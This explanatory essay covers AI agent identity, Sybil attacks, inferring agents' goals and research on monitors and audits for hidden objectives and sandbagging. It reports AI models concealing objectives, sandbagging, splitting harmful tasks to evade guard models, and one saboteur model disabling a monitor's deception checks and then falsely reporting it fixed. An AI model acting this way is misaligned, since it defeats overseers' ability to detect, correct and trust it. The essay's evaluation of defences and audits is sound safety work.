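Most of this is still being drafted. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the working group started in October 2025 and aimed to submit its authentication method for approval by the end of April 2026. The document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an agent's operator states its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to make requests. An operator who intends to steal could falsely give the purpose as "price comparison". Reid and colleagues also list agent identity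 standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

Staufer and colleagues recorded how agents identified themselves at the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable name and range of IP addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Use a browser-like name and a home or local connection | 6 |
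| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the 21 agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but gave substantive comments on only four agents. The makers of business platforms generally leave it to the companies that deploy the agents to decide whether to tell people.

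Some developers argue that their agents needn't follow rules for bots. Perplexity says that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and so may ignore the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to avoid. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser does not identify itself as an agent.

Adoption has widened since then. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser had joined a scheme for recognising authorised agents. Fingerprint, which sells the scheme, claims 100% certainty. That claim can apply only to agents that take part, and it concerns only recognition, so a participating agent could be correctly recognised while committing fraud.

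Businesses may get stronger identification sooner than individuals. Biometric Update describes a proposal from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation for credentials that link an agent to a verified person in a verified organisation and state the limits of the agent's authority. The comparison company could obtain such a credential, but a woman who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop would need something else because she is not an organisation.

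### Fifty endorsements from one man

A provider that can't verify an agent's owner may look at the agent's reputation instead, such as endorsements from other agents. Reputation works badly when one party can pose as many, as in a Sybil attack.

Unique identifiers don't prevent it. *Who is the 'I' in AI* (2026) defines an identifying attribute $f$ by the condition that

$$f(x_1) \neq f(x_2) \quad \text{for all distinct agents } x_1, x_2,$$

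and recommends identifiers that software can generate cryptographically, with no central registry. The condition ensures that no two agents share a name. It places no limit on how many agents can share an owner, and the lack of a registry makes new names almost free.

Suppose that an unfamiliar switching agent arrives at the phone provider with 50 endorsements. Each comes from a different agent with its own identifier and a valid signature. Let $E$ be the set of endorsing agents and $p(e)$ the principal behind agent $e$. If all 50 belong to the same man, then

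$$|E| = 50 \qquad \text{but} \qquad |\{p(e) : e \in E\}| = 1.$$

If one person vouches for an agent under several identities, the provider has only one person's opinion. If that person also runs the agent, the provider has no independent opinion, because he is recommending himself. An agent in AISI's test did the same thing on a small scale when it invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer.

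In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur named the attack in which one party poses as many, and showed how hard it is to stop without a central authority. Participants who know one another only through messages could demand that every identity prove itself by solving a computationally demanding puzzle at the same time. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present $\lfloor \rho \rfloor$ identities ($\rho$ rounded down). For example, a rented data centre can solve a puzzle meant for a laptop thousands of times over. If the puzzles come at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to present any number of identities.

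A bad reputation is also less of a deterrent when names are easy to replace. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled people who can cheat and then return under a new name. They found that the community has to treat newcomers badly until they have earned trust, even though most may be honest. No other arrangement does much better as long as names are free.

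Making new agents earn trust deters small frauds better than large ones. Suppose a new agent has to complete 20 purchases of $2 each before the provider trusts it. A fraudster then pays $40 for each new reputation, which will deter him from stealing a $10 voucher but not a phone number that gives access to a bank account. Raising the price would deter more fraud but also keep out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single free name that they can't replace.

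Many agents can act for the same person. In early 2026, the security company Wiz reportedly found that the more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. Running many agents isn't abusive in itself, but at that average, an apparent consensus among 880 agents could come from ten people. The true number of owners may be lower than 17,000, since one person can open several owner accounts.

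### Binding agents to verified people

To count by principal, the provider needs to know when two agents share a principal. Adler and colleagues (2024) propose personhood credentials for the closely related problem of showing that an online account belongs to a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can prove to a website that she has one without revealing her name, and she appears under a different pseudonym on each site so that the sites can't combine their records. South and colleagues suggest linking such credentials to delegation, so that an agent could enter a space meant for people if it acts for a verified person.

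With these credentials, the 50 endorsements would count as one without anyone learning the man's name. That protects his privacy, but a victim who wants to sue him would need to know who he is, and credentials meant for counting people may be designed to hide this.

Other proposals favour accountability over privacy. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system in which a user stores biometric features in the agent's local configuration, then registers the link between user and agent on a blockchain, where anyone can look it up. This would help trace a harmful agent to its user, but it could let a stranger connect the agent that books a woman's medical appointments with the one that handles her job applications. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that binding an agent to an identity doesn't require publishing the identity. An identity provider could keep the woman's name and release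 it only under a court order, although she would have to trust the provider and the court.

Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, because sites could use the key to track that person. They recommend that the key represent a company or a role instead. This is sensible for web signatures, but the signature alone then can't distinguish the comparison company's honest customers from a thief who has signed up for the same service.

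Requiring credentials can also exclude people. Someone without a passport or a suitable phone may not be able to get a credential, and will be shut out of more sites as more of them require one. She may also need an agent more than most people do, for example if a disability makes websites hard to use.

Self-hosted agents limit what any of these schemes can achieve. Someone who runs an agent on his own laptop can obtain a credential, but no intermediary company can make the agent present it, so a malicious owner can leave it out. The provider then has to decide how to treat visitors without credentials, most of whom are harmless for now. A malicious owner could also pay 50 people to lend him their credentials, but this would be more expensive than creating 50 new identifiers, which is free.

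The case for requiring a verified person behind an agent is therefore strongest where a mistake could do serious harm, as in transferring a phone number, or where the number of people matters, as in endorsing another agent. It is weak for tasks such as reading a price list. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly suggests that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as a company's use of AI with critical infrastructure.

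### Who answers for harm

Even if every name is on record, it may not be clear who should be held liable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who lets an agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' agents and reports an improvement. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

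Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity distinguishes the agents from one another, so that the one that misbehaved can be penalised. They think thin identity will not be enough, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. A penalty could still influence an agent if it made the agent's goal harder to reach.

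Thick identity is difficult to establish because Arbel and colleagues want to distinguish agents by their stable, coherent sets of goals. A court would have to know what the agents were pursuing before it could count them. A hundred copies with the same goal might count as one agent, and a single product might contain several agents.

The proposed solution is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it, AI systems would run it, and it could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would need a digital certificate that can be traced to the owners. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to sort agents by goal, so the courts wouldn't have to. If they shared control with an agent with different goals, that agent could waste the corporation's resources or get it sued. Corporations that chose badly would run out of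 money, and those that survived would tend to have consistent goals.

This argument is about the long-run effects of incentives, and nobody has tried it yet. The certificate is also better suited to some harms than others, because an agent needs one to borrow money or sign a contract in the corporation's name, but not to break into a network. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates, which would be easier to enforce against companies than against a criminal with an open-weight model.

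### A valid signature on a harmful request

Suppose the phone provider adopts all of this, and the woman's agent arrives with a valid signature, an identifier with a clean record, and her unexpired permission to transfer the number. The agent would present the same credentials if hidden text on a web page had hijacked it ten minutes earlier, if it had started to overreach, or if it were following a note in its memory. The thief's own agent would also pass if he had stolen the woman's login.

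Credentials let the provider refuse requests outside the agent's permission, warn the operator about suspicious ones, and give a victim somebody to pursue. GTG-1002's operators would have gained little from signing their agents' requests, because the signatures would have linked their separate intrusions. But when the signature is valid and the request is within scope, the provider knows only who sent the agent and what it may do, so any evidence about the agent's goal has to come from what it does with that permission.

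## Inferring an agent's goal from what it does

An observer infers an agent's goal by estimating how likely its actions would be under each goal it might have. If a visitor to an online marketplace changes the email address on an account and then orders gift cards, the observer can reason that thieves often do this and buyers rarely do. Researchers call this inverse planning because it reverses planning, which works from a goal to actions.

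### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. It is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\; P(\text{goal})$$

Both sides also depend on the environment, which determines what the agent could have done. $P(\text{goal})$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent acts. $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$ is the likelihood, which the observer estimates using a model of how an agent with that goal would behave. Baker and colleagues assumed that an agent usually takes the most efficient route to its goal but sometimes departs from it. A parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the agent follows that route.

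In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. In some mazes, the shortest routes to two of the goals went around the same wall. People rated those two goals about equally likely until the dot passed the wall, after which a single step was enough to tell which one it was heading for. When a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to one goal and the dot didn't take it, people began to doubt that goal much earlier. So an observer can learn from what an agent doesn't do, if the observer knows the agent had the option.

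The model that best matched these ratings assumed that the dot could change its goal along the way, so it gave recent moves more weight than old ones. The same feature would help detect a hijacked agent, because an observer who assumes that goals never change would let a long record of harmless actions outweigh the few that followed the hijacking.

Harmful goals often concern another agent's goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to settings with several agents, so an observer could infer whether one agent was helping or hindering another.

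A marketplace can't list every way to steal an account, so it needs some method of estimating likelihoods for behaviour it has never seen. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), used a planner, a program that finds a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each candidate goal $G$ they ran it twice. One run found the cost of reaching $G$ with a plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the other found the cost with a plan that doesn't. If $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second, their model gives

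$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}.$$

Suppose a visitor changes the email address on an account. A buyer doesn't need to do this, so it adds one action to the buyer's shortest plan and $\Delta = 1$. A thief who leaves the email address alone needs three more actions to stop the owner from seeing the order confirmation, so for the thief $\Delta = -3$. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood of the change is 27% for a buyer and 95% for a thief, so it is about 3.5 times as likely from a thief. With $\beta = 2$, it is about 8.4 times as likely. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how efficient the observer assumes the visitor is.

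Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six simulated domains, including one on computer intrusion with 15 possible goals. Given about a tenth of the intruder's actions, roughly two out of 18, the method always ranked the true goal first or tied for first, with an average of 1.8 goals in the top place. Given half of the actions, it ranked only the true goal first. The results are strong, but the simulated intruders followed the most efficient plan and did not try to hide it. The method was also given the complete list of possible goals and an exact description of how every action worked.

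### A visitor to a marketplace

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the visitors who sign in to a marketplace are thieves using somebody else's account, and the rest are buyers. The prior odds that a visitor is a thief are 1 to 99. The marketplace multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each of the visitor's acts, which is how often thieves do it divided by how often buyers do.

| Act | Thieves who do it | Buyers who do it | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a thief afterwards | Probability of a thief |
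|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in | | | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Reads several product reviews | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 to 99 | 0.5% |
| Opens the page of saved payment cards | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2.5 to 99 | 2.5% |
| Adds a new delivery address | 40% | 8% | 5 | 12.5 to 99 | 11% |
| Changes the account's email address | 40% | 2% | 20 | 250 to 99 | 72% |

None of these acts would be enough on its own. Changing the email address has the highest ratio, but alone it would have raised the probability only to about 17%. Even after all four acts, more than a quarter of such visitors would be honest, so whether the marketplace should stop the order depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

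The calculation assumes that, among thieves and among buyers, doing one act doesn't change the chance of doing the next. Real acts are often connected, as when somebody who has just moved house updates a card and adds an address in the same visit. If buyers who open the card page then add an address as often as thieves who open it, the new address has a ratio of 1 and the final probability is 34% instead of 72%.

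The marketplace probably gets its percentages from past visits that account owners reported as fraud. Those records mostly describe people and scripts. An honest agent may open the card page on every visit to check that the payment will go through, and the ratio of 5 would wrongly count against it each time. The marketplace would need to keep separate figures for agents and update them as agents change.

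### A thief who shops like a buyer

A thief who knows about these ratios can avoid producing them. Suppose his agent reads reviews, opens the card page and adds addresses exactly as often as buyers' agents do, and behaves differently only at the last step. Then for each earlier act $a_i$,

$$\frac{P(a_i \mid \text{thief})}{P(a_i \mid \text{buyer})} = 1,$$

and the probability of a thief is still 1% when the last step comes. Better analysis of the earlier acts wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the goal. The marketplace is in the position of the people watching the dot before it passed the wall. The change of email address then raises the probability to 17%, whereas it reached 72% when the thief was careless.

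Mimicry used to take a thief time, since someone had to read the reviews. An agent can do this on a thousand accounts at once with little effort. Thieves will also adapt to any ratio a marketplace relies on, so ratios estimated from last year's thefts will tend to overstate the evidence against this year's thieves.

But a thief can't imitate a buyer forever, because at some point he has to take something. A marketplace can try to bring that point forward by giving buyers an easy option that is useless to a thief, such as one-click delivery to the account owner's saved address. Many honest visitors would accept, but a thief would have to decline because the goods would go to his victim's house. Declining would count slightly against him, just as ignoring the gap counted against one of the dot's possible goals.

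The phone provider has a harder problem. Honest customers ask to move their numbers every day, so even the thief's last step, which is the same request, may have a ratio close to 1.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Mimicry is a problem because the observer has seen only part of the agent's behaviour. According to a more radical argument, even complete knowledge of the behaviour would not reveal the goal. This argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function (a score for how much the agent values each outcome or action) from what the agent does. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, an observation usually credited to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. In the simplest example, a reward function that scores everything zero makes any behaviour optimal.

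Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take the problem further. They asked how an AI system could learn what people want, but the mathematics also applies to people trying to learn what an AI agent wants. Their argument has four premises.

1. An agent's behaviour $\pi$ results from its reward function $R$ and its way of pursuing rewards, which they call a planner $p$. In symbols, $\pi = p(R)$.
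2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.
3. Watching for longer doesn't help. The argument already grants that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. If a competent planner $p$ with reward $R$ explains the behaviour, then so does a planner that reverses every preference, paired with the reward $-R$. Describing the reversed pair takes hardly any more information.

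An observer can't determine an agent's goal from its behaviour without making additional assumptions. Suppose an agent always chooses the cheapest phone plan. It might want the cheapest plan and be good at getting it, or it might want the most expensive plan and always do the opposite of what it wants.

The fourth premise is the least secure because the length of a description depends on the programming language used to write it. The result holds only for a "reasonable" language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one. The other premises are difficult to reject, but the conclusion is only that observers need assumptions, and everyone who interprets behaviour already makes some. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions about how goals lead to actions.

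The reversed explanation also makes little difference to someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do. A competent thief and a perverse friend of the account's owner would move the phone number in exactly the same circumstances, so they have the same goal in the sense used here.

An observer who has seen only a few acts has to choose between explanations that fit those acts but predict different behaviour later. The choice depends heavily on how competent the observer assumes the agent to be. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, $\beta = 0$ represents an agent that ignores costs. Every likelihood is then one half and every likelihood ratio is 1, so no act is evidence for one goal over another. The observer therefore has to assume some competence to learn anything about the agent's goal, but assuming too much will lead them to mistake blunders for deliberate steps towards a harmful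 goal.

Observers can narrow down an agent's possible goals by assuming that it is fairly competent, that its goal is fairly stable and that only a few goals are plausible in the setting. They can also watch it in situations where the remaining goals lead to different acts, such as when the more expensive phone plan pays the commission. Knowing the assigned task helps most. An operator who asked for a cheaper phone plan knows what the agent should be doing and only has to look for acts that the request doesn't explain.

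### Checking each tool call against the request

She, Liang and Kang (2026) automated this search in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. Provenance analysis traces where something came from. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, pauses each tool call before it runs and looks for its source in the user's request, the tools' documentation and the history of earlier calls. It skips tools that only read information. A language model makes three checks on the rest.

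- **Tool.** The tool has to be relevant to some part of the request. If a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
- **Values.** Each value in the call has to follow from something in the context. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
- **Interpretation.** The context must not support a different action equally well. If the user only says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so it should ask. The model doing this check doesn't see the agent's proposed action, so it can't simply find reasons to approve it.

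She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler methods that each call a language model once. In one, the model just judges whether the action is misaligned, and in the other it considers all three checks at once. They used 11 language models and ran each case five times. The table gives averages across the models.

| | Plain question | Three checks at once | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
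| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The improvement is large, especially because ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs on WorkBench. However, the 2.1% comes from cases chosen because the request left out necessary information, so it mostly measures how well the system catches an agent that guesses. On WorkBench, which has a wider mix of mistakes, the system still missed nearly one misaligned run in five. It also didn't help every model. With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed 7.4% of WorkBench's misaligned runs, while the plain question missed only 2.3% but stopped 45% of the successful runs.

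The checks add about a cent per case, compared with a third of a cent for the plain question, and can add several seconds. They also skip text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, because it has no source to trace. An agent could therefore email a stolen password to an approved recipient without failing the check on values.

ProvenanceGuard is designed for agents that misunderstand their users, and She and colleagues exclude malicious behaviour. This matters because ProvenanceGuard judges each tool call against the agent's own plan, which GPT-5 reconstructed from the records in the tests. A deceptive agent could state a plausible plan and then take steps that fit it. A hijacked agent might also pass the check on values, because the results of earlier tool calls count as evidence, including an account number planted on a web page. The other checks might still catch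 a payment to that account, but the study didn't test this.

A thief's agent passes provenance analysis even more easily. The thief asked it to move the woman's number to his phone, so the tool, the number and the destination all come from his request. Provenance analysis can show that an agent has departed from its task, but not that the task was harmless.

### When the checker does not know the task

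In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) studied agents that harm their owners, the people or companies that deploy them. They argue that a checker can't recognise this kind of harm from the action alone. Forwarding a contract to an outside address is routine if the address belongs to the company's lawyer, but a serious leak if it belongs to a competitor. A checker given only the action must treat both cases the same, so it will get one of them wrong. To get both right, it needs information about what the owner controls, whom the owner trusts and what the owner has authorised.

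Zhang and Jiang tested Nous, a system that combines 46 fixed rules, a language model that reviews uncertain actions, and a final check of files and sequences of calls. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, Nous caught all 176 harmful cases and wrongly flagged none of the 176 harmless ones. On 27 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an outsider plants text to try to redirect an agent, it caught four (14.8%).

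Two weaknesses seem to explain most of the drop. Zhang and Jiang had derived the rules from AgentHarm, where agents run system commands, but the agents in AgentDojo send money and emails through ordinary banking and mail tools. The rules alone caught one of the 27. The language model caught three more, but it wasn't given the user's task, so it couldn't compare the payment the user had requested with the one the agent was making. It therefore had no basis for flagging a payment with a plausible amount and a normal-looking recipient.

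Simply telling the checker the task may not be enough. In a pilot with 12 of the tasks, Zhang and Jiang added the user's goal as a line of text, and the checker caught only one (8.3%). The sample is too small to show that the extra line did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhang and Jiang believe that a checker has to compare the goal with the action explicitly, much as ProvenanceGuard does. They estimate that this would catch 40% to 60% of the tasks, but haven't tested it.

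They also report that an ordinary language model with no special rules caught 16 of the 27 tasks, but only one of 12 when it saw just the tool's name and values. Context probably does matter, as they conclude, but this comparison exaggerates its effect. In the version that caught 16, the model read the attacker's planted instruction instead of the agent's action, and a real monitor wouldn't usually have that instruction picked out for it. The drop therefore reflects the loss of both the surrounding task and the attacker's own words.

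### Harm spread over several steps

Both systems mainly judge one action at a time, which leaves room for a harmful job made of acceptable pieces. Suppose that one in ten honest coding jobs involves reading a file of passwords, and one in ten involves adding a new outside address to a script. If the two are unrelated, one honest job in a hundred involves both. Now suppose that one in ten malicious jobs involves both and the rest involve neither. Each act is equally common in honest and malicious jobs, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the combination is ten times as common in the malicious ones:

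$$\frac{P(\text{both} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{both} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10.$$

A monitor that scores the acts separately and multiplies the results would find no evidence at all.

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,653 tasks on this principle. Each task has a harmful objective, such as stealing data or installing a hidden way back into a system, split into steps that look like ordinary debugging, testing or maintenance. The researchers gave the steps to four guard models, small language models trained to flag unsafe text. Given only the first step, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, the best one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 27%, and the other three between 15% and 17%.

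These figures show that the guard models catch more harm when they see more steps, but still miss most of it. The study gives no false positive rate, so it's unclear how well the guards separate harmful tasks from harmless ones. The guards also read only the instructions, before any agent had acted on them. A monitor that followed the agent's actions would have more evidence.

Feng and colleagues found that an agent using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-Coder carried out the harm in 73.6% of the tasks. They also judged some runs after each round of instructions. For an agent using OpenClaw with Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of runs judged harmful rose from 30% after the first round to 68% after the third. Many runs were already harmful after one round, so the harm isn't always as hidden as the design intends. Still, a monitor that stopped reading after the first round would have missed more than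 half of the runs judged harmful by the third.

The judge in these runs was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had been given the harmful objective. This made its task much easier than a monitor's, because a monitor has to identify a possible harmful objective before it can check whether the agent's steps would achieve it.

GTG-1002's operators split up their espionage in a similar way, and Anthropic detected them by looking at activity across sessions. Zhang and Jiang found some support for monitoring sequences in a second test of 60 cases where an outsider had taken control of an agent. Checking actions one by one caught 43% of the cases, and adding the check of files and sequences raised this to 93%. But one of the researchers had written and labelled the cases after tuning the system, so the 93% figure is probably too optimistic.

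### What the phone provider could reproduce

An operator could use any of these methods, since it has the request, the tool calls and their results. It could also read the model's visible reasoning, though whether that reasoning is honest is a separate question. The phone provider can see only what happened on its own site.

It could still do the marketplace calculation with its own records of past fraud, but it would have few acts to work with, perhaps a form and a couple of page visits, and a careful thief would make those look normal. It couldn't run ProvenanceGuard because it doesn't have the woman's request. Asking the agent for the request wouldn't solve this, since a thief's agent could invent one that matches the form.

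A signed delegation naming the new account would be a partial substitute, because the provider could check that account against the one in the form, much as ProvenanceGuard checks an amount against the user's request. A broad permission or a stolen login would still defeat this check.

The provider also can't see steps that take place elsewhere. A thief's agent might collect the woman's date of birth from one site, reset her email password on another and then approach the provider, which would see only the last and most ordinary-looking step.

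The provider can change the situation so that the honest agent and the thief's agent have to act differently before the number moves. It could send a message naming the new account to the woman's current phone and wait for her to approve. She can reply in seconds, while the thief would need her phone. This would also protect her from her own agent if someone had hijacked it, as long as the agent can't read or answer her text messages. But honest customers who are moving their number after losing their phone would fail the check.

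## Testing an agent before trusting it

The phone provider's text message works because an honest agent and a thief's agent get different results before the number moves. Anyone who controls an agent can set up situations like this in advance, with invented customers and no real money, and repeat them many times. In a divergence test, the agent faces a choice where pursuing a suspected goal would require a different action from doing its assigned task.

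### Separating two goals

Suppose a price-comparison company tells its switching agent to find the lowest bill but worries that the agent instead looks for the plan that pays the company the most. The company could test this in six steps.

1. It writes down the suspected goal, and the results that would count against it, before running anything. Otherwise it could find a sinister explanation for whatever the agent happens to do.
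2. It builds a situation where the two goals conflict. The cheapest plan pays no commission, and a plan that costs $3 more a month pays $40.
3. It changes one feature at a time. The customer, the prices and the order of the plans stay the same, and only the commission changes.
4. It runs each version many times, because an agent can choose differently on the same input, and clears the agent's memory between runs.
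5. It reads the trajectories as well as counting the choices.
6. It tries to explain each bad choice as error or confusion, corrects the supposed mistake and runs the test again.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version of the test | Runs in which the agent chose the dearer plan, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Neither plan pays commission | 11 |
| The dearer plan pays $40 and the agent can see this | 63 |
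| The dearer plan pays $40 but the agent can't see this | 12 |

The agent chooses the more expensive plan far more often when it can see the commission, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The agent could still be making an innocent mistake. Its trajectories might show it subtracting the $40 commission from the customer's bill as if it were a discount, which would make the more expensive plan look cheaper over the first year. If so, telling the agent who receives the money should bring the number of times it chooses that plan back to about 11. If the number stays near 63, the company has good evidence of a divergent goal.

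Confusion is often the right explanation. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out well-defined parts of a task but not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. But confusion doesn't always excuse an agent. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses false beliefs that don't respond properly to evidence. If the switching agent still treats the commission as a discount after several clear corrections, its customers lose as much money as they would if it wanted the commission.

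### Four teams and a hidden objective

The company can run this test only if it suspects the right goal. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied whether investigators could find a goal without knowing what to look for.

Researchers gave a model a goal in stages. First they trained it on documents about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective when questioned. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

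Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, searches of the training data, and tools for examining the model's internals. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the objective. One team's failure is weak evidence about how much access matters, but a counterparty on the open web usually has even less access than that team.

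### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a company can start an automated auditor from scratch each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator played the same game and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

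A second Anthropic auditor searched more broadly and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. To find them, it produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, lets others run this kind of broad search. An auditor model plays the users and tools in a scenario for the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript for deception and other misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that AISI made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

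In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automated investigator could identify a model's hidden behaviour using different tools. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

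| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second model that writes many varied pieces of text for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator perform worse. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from them. The honesty tool led models to falsely confess to misbehaviour.

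The best tools showed the investigator what to vary in its tests. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which an investigator would never notice without claiming to work there. One tool had the tested model write user messages, many of which mentioned working at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and, in one group of models, identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

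Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a real model with a harmful goal. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless one.

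### Accusing harmless models

The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their real ability during a test. An investigating team received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and spent up to 160 person-hours on them. It classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In a second phase, with permission to retrain the models and up to 80 more person-hours, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

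An opposing team made the test deliberately hard by training the sandbaggers to escape detection and giving the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues think this setup represents a malicious developer better than it represents an accidental fault. They also warn that ten models and one investigating team are too few to estimate error rates.

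Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an easier case. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and added two harmless models. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results, and he identified all five correctly.

The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages hid it because even the harmless models often behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor turned off its checks for deception, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

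One of the harmless models also gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher looked for more examples of clear sabotage, found none, and put the probability that this model was a saboteur below 50%, as he had before. A rule of rejecting any model after one bad transcript would have rejected this harmless one.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the comparison company fixes its agent, runs 300 independent tests and sees no harmful act. If the agent's true rate of harmful runs is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate left is

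$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1%. A quick approximation is $3/n$. If the company then runs the agent for 100,000 customers, the tests still permit about 1,000 harmful runs. The real number could be zero, but 300 clean tests can't show that.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful runs this permits in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
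| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

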